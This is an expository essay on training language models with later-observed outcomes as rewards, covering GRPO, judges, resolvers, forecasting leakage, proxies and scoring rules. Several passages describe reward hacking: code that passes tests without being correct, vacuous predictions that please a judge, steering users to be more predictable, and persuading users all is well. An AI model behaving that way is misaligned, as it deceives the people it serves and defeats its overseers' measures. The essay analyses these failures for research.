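# Later-observed outcomes as rewards for training language models

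## Rewards, groups and judges in language model training

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. After this first stage of training, the model can continue any text but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further. Much of this further training uses rewards. The model answers a prompt, a person or program scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

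One source of the score is a later-observed outcome, a fact about the world that somebody records after the model's answer was due and that is then used to score the answer. Suppose a model is asked in March whether a bill will pass by June, and it answers 70%. Nobody can score that answer in March, but by July anyone can check the parliamentary record. Or suppose a program logs what a person does at a computer, with her consent, and the model is asked what she will open next. Half a minute later she opens the budget spreadsheet, and the program logs it. Neither case needs an expert to write out the right answer, because the answer can be recorded once the event has happened.

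### Training by reward

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and each full answer sampled from it a completion. Because the policy draws its tokens at random, the same prompt can produce different completions, some better than others. The training algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in the better completions and lowers it for those in the worse ones. Each training step changes the policy very little, and a training run consists of many steps.

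Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, contrasts this with instruction fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. A reward applies to the response as a whole and also steers the model away from bad responses. This is useful for forecasting because nobody has to know what the ideal analysis of a bill's chances looks like, as long as there is some way to score the analyses the model produces.

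### Preference rewards and verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the success of ChatGPT's first release, bases its rewards on people's preferences. People say which of several answers they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then train the language model, or policy, to score well with the reward model. The method works for anything people have opinions about, from the tone of an email to the layout of a recipe. Its weakness is that the reward model's score is, as Lambert puts it, a proxy at best for what people want. He warns of over-optimization, where training keeps raising the score without bringing the answers closer to what people want. The usual precaution is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy. According to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*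 (2025), the penalty is used because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

A verifiable reward comes from an objective check of the model's answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", kept the objective of RLHF but replaced the reward model with a verification function. The function gives a fixed reward for a provably correct answer and zero for anything else. In mathematics, it compares the model's final answer with the known solution, and in code, it runs the program against unit tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds proof checkers, database lookups for factual questions, and wins and losses in games. A win in a game is already a later-observed outcome, since nobody can observe it until some time after the move. In *What Broke & Why*, a handbook for people who run such training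 on small budgets, Verma (2026) describes preference tuning as teaching taste against a learned judge and verifiable rewards as teaching judgment against a program.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, a deterministic checker removes the error of the reward model, and the only remaining failure is an answer that passes the check without being correct, such as code that exploits a gap in the tests. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that checkers also reject correct answers. They model the checker as a noisy channel with a separate error rate for each kind of mistake, and correct the training update accordingly. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) treats both hand-written and learned rewards as open to exploitation. The more cautious view seems better, because although a unit test can't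 be swayed by flattery, it checks only what its writer thought to check.

### Where automatic checking stops

Verifiable rewards apply to fewer tasks than preferences do. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, call data unverifiable if no reasonably simple automatic procedure can verify the ground-truth answer. Most of the existing successes with verifiable rewards use questions with short answers, typically an integer or a brief expression. Long proofs in ordinary mathematical prose are unverifiable by this definition, because judging them takes an expert. Nearly all the everyday work that people give an assistant is also unverifiable.

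Evidence suggests that training a model to reason about mathematics does not carry over well to other tasks. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, found that open models trained on mathematical rewards trailed ordinary instruction-tuned models on WildBench, a benchmark built from real user queries. They then trained models of seven and eight billion parameters to reason before answering, but returned to a learned model of human preference for the reward. Those models beat the mathematics-trained ones by 10 to 25 points on average across tests of chat and creative writing, though the size of the gap may not carry over to larger models. Tang and colleagues instead rewarded a chain of reasoning according to how probable it made a known reference answer.

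Neither remedy helps much with the bill. In March there is no reference answer to make more probable, and a person who prefers one forecast to another is only adding a further forecast. But after a certain date, a simple check exists. The same is true for the person at the computer. Training on later-observed outcomes extends verifiable rewards to questions of this kind, with a delay between the answer and its score.

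### Comparing completions within a group

A single reward says little on its own. A score of 0.5 may be excellent for a hard question and poor for an easy one, so the algorithm needs a baseline, some estimate of what the policy would normally score on this prompt. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older and widely used algorithm, obtains its baseline from an additional network that is typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the policy produces a group of completions, 64 in that paper's experiments, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. The advantage of completion i in a group of G is then

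A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is its reward. A positive advantage makes the completion more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The original version also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how widely they spread.

Take four completions with rewards 0.15, 0.52, 0.72 and 0.41. Their mean is 0.45 and their standard deviation about 0.206.

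| Completion | Reward | Advantage | Advantage divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | −0.30 | −1.46 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 0.41 | −0.04 | −0.19 |

Completion 3 gains the most and completion 1 loses the most, while the other two barely change. Adding 0.2 to all four rewards would leave every advantage unchanged, because the mean would also rise by 0.2. If all four rewards were equal, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group. This is common when rewards can only be 0 or 1, since it happens whenever a question is so easy that every completion succeeds or so hard that none does.

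Dividing by the standard deviation gives very easy and very hard questions extra weight in training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out that this happens because the standard deviation is small when almost all completions succeed or almost all fail. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, quantify the effect for 0/1 rewards. If a share p of the completions is correct, the weight of the update is proportional to p(1 − p) without the division and to the square root of p(1 − p) with it. A question that one completion in eight gets right therefore carries 44% of the weight of an evenly split question without the division, and 66% with it.

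Dividing by the standard deviation can do more harm when rewards are graded. Suppose a group scores 0.70, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.71, and the differences are only scoring noise. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of plus and minus 0.005, which are rightly close to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation turns them into plus and minus 1, so the policy learns from the noise as strongly as it would from real differences in quality.

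*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out this division. It also stops dividing each completion's update by its length, which in ordinary GRPO gives long wrong answers a smaller penalty per token. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the variant kept responses from growing without limit and made incorrect ones much shorter. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares these three common algorithms by how each uses the group's standard deviation. DAPO discards groups in which every completion gets the same reward.

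GRPO can use rewards from any source. The DeepSeekMath experiments used a learned reward model, which the developers had trained on labels from a correctness rule. A formula, a unit test or another language model can also supply the rewards.

### Judges, resolvers and reward hacking

The forecast about the bill is a probability and the outcome is yes or no, so a proper scoring rule (a formula that rewards a forecaster most, on average, for stating its true belief) can turn the two into a reward. No formula settles how good a prediction about the person at the computer is when, for example, the completion reads "she will go back to the budget and correct the March totals" and the log records that she opened the spreadsheet and edited a chart.

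Developers give such comparisons to a judge, a language model that reads completions and scores them. Before the judge scores anything, a resolver, which is a model or process, determines the outcome from the record. The resolver doesn't see any of the policy's completions, because they could bias its reading of the record. For example, a resolver that had just read four confident predictions of a budget correction might well find one in an ambiguous log.

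Reward hacking means raising the reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. In coding, it can produce a program that passes the tests but fails on other inputs. In predicting behaviour, the policy might learn to write "she will continue with her current work", which is almost always true but of little use, if the judge scores it well. A recorded outcome gives only partial protection, because it establishes what happened but a model that can err still compares the prediction with it.

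### Outcomes that the model can and cannot affect

The discussion so far has assumed unaffected outcomes, which the model's output cannot change. For example, a forecast stored in a training file does not change a parliamentary vote, so the policy can raise its reward only by predicting better or by exploiting the scoring. An affected outcome is one that the output can change. The same question can involve either kind of outcome. Suppose a model predicts that a user will open the budget spreadsheet. If the prediction stays hidden, her next click is unaffected. If the software displays it as a suggestion, she may click on it because it was suggested, and a policy under training can then earn reward by making people more predictable.

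*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the broadest case for taking rewards from the world, and it deals almost entirely with affected outcomes. Silver and Sutton argue that high-quality human data is running out as a source of improvement, and that human scoring is inherently limited because experts rate a health plan or a proposed experiment before anyone has tried it. They expect this "human prejudgement" to impose a ceiling, because a policy cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They propose using grounded rewards instead, which are signals that arise from the environment, such as resting heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, exam results for a language tutor, or measured tensile strength for an agent that designs materials. A person's report also counts if it describes a consequence, such as how a cake tasted, rather than a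 prediction based on the recipe.

The distinction between judging an action and measuring its consequence is sound, and it applies to forecasts as well as cakes. But the essay offers limited evidence for its ambitious claims. Its main recent example is AlphaProof, which began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system, on its way to a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This shows that training can work very well with an automatic checker. It shows little about training on heart rates or exam results, where the signal is slow, noisy and affected by many things besides the model's advice.

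Silver and Sutton recognize that a single measured quantity makes a dangerous goal. They propose a reward function that selects and combines signals based on what the user asks for, and keeps adjusting to the user's feedback. Asked to improve someone's fitness, the system might reward a mixture of heart rate, sleep and steps, and change the mixture if the user grows dissatisfied. They argue that people could often fix a badly chosen reward by trial and error before it did great harm, though they concede that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. But the user's satisfaction is also an outcome that the assistant affects, and the assistant can raise it either by improving the user's fitness or by persuading the user that all is well.

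## How a later event becomes a training reward

Suppose developers want to train a policy on the question of whether the bill will pass by 30 June 2026. They choose a prediction time, say 10 March. They then apply the time mask, which limits the policy to information dated at or before that time, so it can read newspapers from 9 March but not 11 March. The policy samples a group of completions, each ending in a probability. A resolver uses later records to establish whether the bill passed. A formula turns each probability into a reward, and GRPO updates the policy using the advantages within the group.

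Developers can carry out these steps as events unfold (live training) or use events that have already ended (replay). The table shows how the bill would be used in both, for a model whose training data ends in December 2025.

| Step | Replay | Live training |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the prediction time | In July, developers pick 10 March 2026 | The prediction time is the present, 10 March 2026 |
| Apply the time mask | On 20 July, software withholds everything dated after 10 March | There is nothing to withhold, since later articles do not exist yet |
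| Sample the completions | 20 July | 10 March |
| Establish the outcome | 6 July, from the parliamentary record | 6 July, from the parliamentary record |
| Compute the rewards | 20 July, moments after sampling | 6 July, 118 days after sampling |
| Update the policy | 20 July | 6 July, after other updates have changed the policy |

Suppose the bill passed on 11 June, and four completions had given it probabilities of 55%, 70%, 85% and 40%. If the reward is one minus the squared error, they receive 0.80, 0.91, 0.98 and 0.64. The average is 0.83, so the update makes the reasoning that ended at 85% more likely and the reasoning that ended at 40% less likely.

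### Replay and live training

Most training of this kind uses replay. In *Future-as-Label*, for example, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) generated all their questions and outcomes before training began, and they list the lack of live training as a limitation. Because the outcomes are already known, the current policy can answer thousands of old questions in a day and receive its rewards at once, and developers can repeat the run with different settings.

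Replay works only if the model's output would not have changed the outcome. The parliamentary record can be used to score a forecast that nobody made in March, because the vote would have gone the same way if someone had. But if a log shows only what a user did after reading one reply, it can't be used to score a different reply, since nobody knows how she would have responded to it. Training on users' reactions therefore requires collecting new reactions as the policy changes.

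Another problem in live training is that the completions are old. By 6 July the policy is no longer the one that answered on 10 March. GRPO can correct for a small gap by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability when sampled, with the ratio clipped to stay close to 1. But small changes compound over a long answer. If the current policy makes each token of a 500-token completion just 1% less probable, the whole completion is about 150 times less likely than it was in March, and the update mostly concerns an answer the policy would no longer give.

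In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Lambert expects developers to overcome this by making their algorithms stable on outdated completions. He is less confident about tasks that take hours or days to produce feedback, because reinforcement learning usually needs many attempts at a problem and slow tasks allow few. A short horizon avoids much of the difficulty. For example, if a model predicts what someone will click in the next half minute, the outcome is known before the policy has changed.

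### When "not yet" looks like "no"

When developers stop collecting data, some outcomes are still unknown. Online advertisers faced this problem long before language model developers did. They want to know the probability that a click on an advertisement will lead to a purchase, which they call a conversion. Chapelle (2014) pointed out in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* that the purchase can come up to a month after the click. A click without a purchase may therefore mean that the person will never buy, or that too little time has passed to tell.

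Chapelle's solution was to model the delay as well as the purchase. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, set out the mathematics. Let p be the probability that a click ever leads to a purchase, and let the delays follow an exponential distribution with rate λ. A click of age a then shows no purchase with probability

P(no purchase yet) = 1 − p + p·e^(−λa)

Here 1 − p is the share of people who will never buy, and the last term is the share who will buy but have not yet. If p is 20% and the average delay is ten days, only 7.9% of people have bought five days after clicking, so a system that counts everyone else as a "no" learns a probability of 7.9% instead of 20%. Of the people who have not bought by then, 13% still will. After thirty days, only 1.2% of those who have not bought still will, so counting them as a "no" does little harm.

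Simply waiting thirty days also means that the system makes its predictions from old data. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that in a 2020 dataset from the advertising company Criteo, 58.7% of conversions came on the first day and the rest were spread evenly over a long period. *Follow the Prophet* (2021) describes an alternative in which the system labels every click "no" immediately and adds a second copy labelled "yes" if a purchase arrives. The training formula includes a correction for the false negatives. The Criteo figures also suggest caution about the exponential assumption, because a single exponential curve with 59% of conversions on day one would have 99% of them by day five. Chapelle's model partly addresses this by letting the rate differ between clicks.

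With forecasting questions, the bias can be upward or downward. A developer might have 100 questions asking whether something will happen by 31 December, of which 30 will resolve "yes" at times spread evenly through the year. By the end of June, 15 of the events will have happened. If the developer counts the other 85 questions as "no", the policy learns a rate of 15%. If the developer keeps only the settled questions, it learns a rate of 100%, because no question can settle as "no" before the deadline.

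Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found the second mistake in published test sets. One dataset of questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" That question could only have resolved so early if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had this flaw, as did at least 10% in another. Developers can avoid it by including a question only when every possible answer could have been confirmed by now. This usually means waiting for the deadline, even if the event happened months before.

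### How the future leaks into a replay

In a replay, the policy predicts an event whose outcome is already known. If any information about the outcome reaches the policy, the reward goes to recall instead of forecasting. Leakage does more damage in training than in a test, where it only inflates a score. Suppose one of four completions runs a search that finds a page revealing the result of a vote on a bill. That completion receives the highest reward in its group, and the policy learns to search in that way, which is useless for a bill that hasn't been decided.

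The policy's own memory is the most direct route. *OracleProto*, a framework by Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, therefore admits a question only if

model's knowledge cutoff ≤ prediction time < time of resolution

The rule is sound, but stated cutoffs are not always reliable. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o whose official cutoff was October 2023. When they asked it when President Biden had met President Xi that year, it could not identify a meeting. When the system prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, the model correctly answered 15 November. They acknowledge that this may have been a guess, since in October the press had discussed a possible visit. They advise leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date, since its weights cannot contain information about later events. Telling the model to ignore later information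 is a poor substitute. Ma and colleagues cite earlier studies in which neither that instruction nor a historical date in the prompt reliably kept later knowledge out of the model's answers.

Even a slight memory of the outcome can greatly improve a forecast's score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a leaky forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast and the true outcome, with weight w on the outcome. They use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), for which lower is better. The leak reduces the honest forecast's score by a fraction w(2 − w). If the honest forecast for the bill was 40% and the bill passed, the score is 0.36. With w at one half, the forecast becomes 70% and the score falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

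The usual check for this kind of leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of it on five leading models, using only questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have memorized the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, which auditors take as evidence of leakage. The likely reason is that a model's training data is more useful for predicting events soon after its cutoff than events in later months. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot distinguish this effect from memorization. They recommend looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one that has an earlier cutoff. With these methods, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that the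 usual check would have flagged, though they could have missed small leaks.

#### Search results and edited pages

Many forecasting systems let the model search the web and use a date filter to hide later information. Paleka and colleagues collected examples of such filters failing. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often they fail in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, set the filter to the day each question opened, and fetched about 100 pages per question. Google returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff for 71% of the questions, and a page that directly revealed the answer for 41%. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

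Often the page had changed since its publication date. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. In other cases the article was old, but a sidebar advertised a newer one. Some pages displayed a false date. An omission could also reveal the answer. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which showed that there had not been one by 2024.

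El Lahib and colleagues then took 93 yes-or-no questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, and gave the pages to a language model, gpt-oss-120b.

| Pages given to the model | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 0.242 |
| Only pages with major leaks or the answer itself | 0.108 |

Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the clean pages barely helped and nearly all the apparent skill came from the leaks. The gap is hard to dismiss, but it might be a different size on an ordinary set of questions, because the experiment deliberately used questions with severe leaks and the same model both graded the pages and made the forecasts.

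Filtering search results by date also does not stop later events from affecting their ranking. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only with the pandemic. Even if every page is old, a current search engine selects and ranks pages based on what is considered important today. A frozen collection of old pages has the same problem if a modern search engine ranks them.

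Ma and colleagues use software that adds the cutoff date to each search, so the model cannot change it. A separate detector then removes results that contain information from after that date. The detector receives the result and the cutoff date but not the question or its answer. An audit found leakage in 1.37% of the remaining results. Each forecast could draw on up to 20 results, so if the leaks were randomly distributed, about a quarter of forecasts that used all 20 would include at least one leaked result.

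#### Questions written with hindsight

Developers need thousands of questions and often have a language model write them from news reports. These reports mostly cover things that happened, and the questions include details from them. Paleka and colleagues quote a question that nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a particular street in Detroit in early November 2024. By their subjective estimate, over 90% of the questions in that dataset were this specific. Simple classifiers could use such details to answer more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly. Conversely, a company that closes early in the year disappears from the news, so few questions about its autumn revenue get written. Turtel and colleagues avoided the problem by generating each question only from articles published before the prediction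 time.

Training can also leak outcomes. If the policy learns from a question about who won an election and is later asked who won the primary, the first answer is a strong hint to the second. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues point out that the policy then trains only on short forecasts, about events soon after the last one it learned about. They offer no complete solution. The leakage is probably less severe with rewards than with training on written answers, because a reward conveys much less about what happened.

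### Describing, resolving and scoring

A language model may do three jobs between the event and the reward. In the computer-user example, a describing model turns the raw log into a sentence such as "she opened the budget spreadsheet and edited a chart". A resolver uses that description to answer a definite question, such as whether she corrected the March totals. A judge then scores the policy's predictions. The bill example needs only a resolver, because parliament has already described the event and a formula does the scoring.

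The most important difference between these models is which of them reads the completions. Turtel and colleagues used a frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as their resolver and gave it later news but none of the policy's output. They argue that its errors "introduce noise but do not induce endogenous reward signals", meaning that nothing the policy writes can cause an error in its own favour. A judge does read the completions, so when two predictions make the same claim, it may score the longer or more confident one higher. Training then makes that style more common, whether or not the predictions improve.

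Turtel and colleagues are right about persuasion, but "noise" understates the problem when errors are biased in one direction. If a resolver answers "no" whenever it finds no report of an event, it will be wrong about many small events, because these often go unreported. Over thousands of questions, the policy would learn from the rewards alone to give small events lower probabilities, without ever addressing the resolver. Discarding the cases the resolver is unsure about, as Turtel and colleagues did, reduces the errors but probably removes more cases where nothing happened and nothing was reported than cases where an event was well reported.

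Random errors in recorded outcomes also distort the reward. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% for one search-based resolver. If 3% of outcomes are recorded the wrong way round, the forecast that earns the highest average reward for a 99% certain event is 96%, so the policy learns to be underconfident on questions where high confidence is justified. More careful resolution can fix this problem but not a judge's bias toward confident prose. Giving the judge the resolver's finding as a fixed statement limits the effect of that bias.

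### Short-term proxies for distant outcomes

Some outcomes take years, and no developer will wait that long for a reward. Economists have a well-developed method for this situation. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, studied a job training experiment in California with nine years of employment records. Their method uses historical data to predict a long-term outcome Y from short-term outcomes S and background characteristics X:

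surrogate index = E[Y | S, X]

Researchers then compute this prediction for everyone in the experiment and compare the averages for people who did and did not receive the training. Employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the long-term effect on average employment rates, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full nine years.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this. Assignment to the training must be as good as random, given people's characteristics. Once the short-term outcomes are known, knowing who received the training must not help predict the long-term outcome. The relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes must be the same in the historical data as in the experiment.

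When these fail, a treatment can improve the proxy but worsen the outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this can happen on a subscription service. Suppose a change increases daily use by ten minutes for 900 loyal customers and reduces it by two minutes for 100 who were thinking of leaving. Average use rises by 8.8 minutes, but cancellations may also rise.

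Industry experience with short-term proxies is fairly encouraging. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who mostly agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But two months is still short, and the exceptions can be worrying. Facebook gave a random group of users a news feed with fewer quality controls, and removing the controls on clickbait and ad-heavy pages had the most effect. After one month these users were more active by most measures and were shown about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

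The Netflix figure covers only changes that employees thought worth testing. A training algorithm makes thousands of small changes and keeps whatever raises the reward, so if the reward is short-term activity and clickbait raises it, the algorithm will find clickbait. A proxy that is right about 95% of human proposals could be wrong about most of the changes that training eventually finds. Combining several proxies into a surrogate index may help. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of choosing which customers to target, and choosing them by one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat existing practice. After the first month, effect estimates from the surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. Sigerson and colleagues still conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, if only to check the proxies.

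### Rewards from predicted outcomes

Developers can also use another model's prediction of the outcome as the reward, instead of a proxy. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this for AI research in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. Their policy proposes changes to how a language model is built or trained, and the true outcome is how much the change reduces that model's error after training. Each proposal needs its own experiment to measure this, whereas the vote on the bill scores every forecast at once. Lin and colleagues estimate that one experiment takes 45 hours on a high-end graphics processor. A modest reinforcement learning run would need 25,600 of these experiments, which would cost more than $16 million.

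Lin and colleagues replace most of these experiments with a "research world model", a frozen language model that reads the records of real experiments and predicts how much a new proposal would help. The predicted gain, scaled and capped to limit the effect of extreme values, becomes the main part of the reward. The policy may drift towards proposals that the predictor overrates. Lin and colleagues write the true objective as the average predicted gain plus the predictor's average bias, and training raises the predicted gain without measuring the bias.

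To address this, they periodically run the current policy's proposals that the predictor rates most highly and add the measured results to the records the predictor reads. Testing the top-rated proposals is sensible because an overrated proposal does the most harm when it earns a high reward. When the records were not updated, the predictor eventually ranked the policy's proposals worse than random guessing would.

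With the regular updates, the trained 27-billion-parameter policy did well on tasks it had not seen, where Lin and colleagues measured every result with real training runs. For conventional language models, its proposals reduced error by an average of 0.017 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.006 for GPT-6-sol, a frontier model given 300 experimental records to read. Before training, the policy's proposals increased error by an average of 0.008. But the trained policy beat GPT-6-sol with its records in only 52% of direct comparisons, and 39% of its proposals increased error, compared with 30% for GPT-6-sol.

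The method works here partly because a ranking of proposals can be useful even if the predicted gains are wrong. In forecasting, such errors matter more. If a predictor gives the bill a 60% chance and that figure replaces the vote, a proper scoring rule gives the policy the highest reward for answering 60%. The policy learns to imitate the predictor, including its mistakes, and has no way to learn that such bills usually fail. An observed vote adds information that neither model had in March.

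Lin and colleagues could also check their predictor whenever they were willing to pay for another experiment. Nobody can buy an early measurement of employment nine years from now, so a predictor of it can drift for years before anyone has the records to correct it.

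## Forecasting events: rewards computed by a formula

For a yes-or-no event, the reward depends only on the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Most developers use either the Brier score, (p − y)², with its sign reversed so that higher is better, or the log score:

log score = y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)

The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A 70% forecast that the bill will pass scores −0.36 if it passes and −1.20 if it fails, and a perfect forecast scores 0.

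### Why honest probabilities score best

Both formulas are proper scoring rules. To see why, suppose the evidence available in March supports a probability q that the bill will pass. A forecaster who states p receives log p with probability q and log(1 − p) otherwise, so the expected score is

q·log p + (1 − q)·log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). It is positive when p is below q, zero when p equals q and negative when p is above q, so the expected score has a single peak, at p = q. The expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest at the same point. No forecaster can avoid the second term, which is 0.21 for an event with a 70% chance, so an average Brier score of about 0.2 may reflect hard questions as much as poor forecasting.

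The table gives the expected scores when q is 70%. The last column is for a simpler rule, which scores a forecast 1 if it was on the right side of 50% and 0 otherwise.

| Stated probability | Expected log score | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected reward for the right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.632 | 0.220 | 0.70 |
| 70% | −0.611 | 0.210 | 0.70 |
| 80% | −0.639 | 0.220 | 0.70 |
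| 90% | −0.765 | 0.250 | 0.70 |
| 99% | −1.389 | 0.294 | 0.70 |

Under the simpler rule, a forecast of 99% earns as much as one of 70%, so the rule doesn't discourage exaggeration, and random sampling encourages it. If a policy's sampled forecasts scatter around 60%, some will fall below 50% and usually be wrong, but almost none will if they scatter around 95%. The policy can therefore raise its reward by moving its forecasts away from 50%, regardless of the evidence. Rewarding closeness to the outcome, with 1 − |p − y|, is even worse. When q = 70%, the expected reward is 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 100%.

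The log and Brier scores differ mainly on extreme forecasts. If an event does not happen, forecasts of 99% and 99.9% receive almost the same Brier score, 0.980 and 0.998, but log scores of −4.6 and −6.9. A forecast of 100% would receive a log score of minus infinity. A model trained with the log score therefore learns more about rare events, but one surprising outcome can dominate a training step.

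Researchers also report calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies. To compute the expected calibration error, they sort forecasts into bins and average the gap between the mean forecast in each bin and the share of its events that happened. Calibration alone does not show skill. If 30% of bills pass, a forecaster who says 30% for every bill is perfectly calibrated but does not identify which bills are more likely to pass.

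### What a single outcome teaches

A proper scoring rule gives the honest forecast the best score on average, but the bill is voted on only once. Suppose the bill's true chance of passing is 70%, and four completions forecast 40%, 55%, 70% and 85%. If the reward is one minus the Brier score, the advantages are as follows.

| Forecast | Advantage if the bill passes | Advantage if it fails | Average, weighted 70% to 30% |
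|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.19 | +0.26 | −0.06 |
| 55% | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| 70% | +0.08 | −0.07 | +0.03 |
| 85% | +0.15 | −0.30 | +0.01 |

The correct forecast, 70%, never earns the highest reward on a single bill. If the bill passes, the update favours 85%, and if it fails, the update favours 40% and makes the model less likely to forecast 70%. The 70% forecast earns the highest reward only on average over many similar bills.

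Comparing completions within a group does not remove this luck, because they all share the same outcome. With the Brier reward, the advantage of completion i is

A_i = 2y(p_i − p̄) − (p_i² − average of p²)

where p̄ is the group's average forecast. Subtracting the group average has removed a term in y² that affected every completion equally. But y remains in the first term, so the outcome still decides whether high or low forecasts gain. Sampling 32 completions instead of four gives a better estimate of the group average but no further information about the bill.

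Scoring forecasts on more questions reduces the effect of luck. When an event has a 70% chance of happening, a 70% forecast scores better than an 85% forecast by an average of 0.0225, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.14. It takes about 150 questions with independent outcomes for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error. Questions about the same election add less information, since a single surprise can settle many of them.

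This explains the interest in generating questions automatically. *FutureWorld* (2026), a live training system, produces an average of 2,047 questions a day. Another option is to reward the reasoning as well as the outcome. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) uses a rubric with one criterion that penalizes changes in probability that the evidence does not support. Such a penalty need not depend on luck, but someone or something has to apply the rubric. The benefits also depended on the training method. On 126 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, a forecaster trained with PPO in the simpler of two set-ups did worse than the untrained model.

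### Selecting and ranking forecasts

Early work used outcomes to choose training examples. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had language models write 16 forecasts for each question, with reasoning. They kept the forecasts that had a better Brier score than the crowd (the combined forecast of the people on the site that posed the question). This and a further filter left 13,253 of 73,632 pieces of reasoning, and they fine-tuned GPT-4 to imitate the 6,000 most recent.

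This kind of selection encourages overconfidence. Suppose the crowd correctly gives an event 70%, and the candidates say 55% or 85%. When the event happens, only the 85% forecasts beat the crowd, and when it doesn't, only the 55% forecasts do. The selected forecasts then average 76%. Halawi and colleagues anticipated this, so before training they discarded forecasts more than 15 points from the crowd's and averaged the rest with the crowd's. In this example, that brings the average down to 73%.

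On 914 test questions, the full system had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd. Without the fine-tuned model the score was 0.186, and without news retrieval as well it was 0.206. News retrieval therefore lowered the score by nearly three times as much as training on selected forecasts did.

In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) sampled two differing forecasts for each of 9,427 Polymarket questions and ranked the one nearer to the outcome above the other. This ranking no longer required a crowd forecast for comparison. They then applied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text in each pair more probable relative to the other. As a control, they trained the same models on randomly ranked pairs. The table gives Brier scores on 2,300 later questions.

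| Model, 14 billion parameters | Before training | Trained on random rankings | Trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

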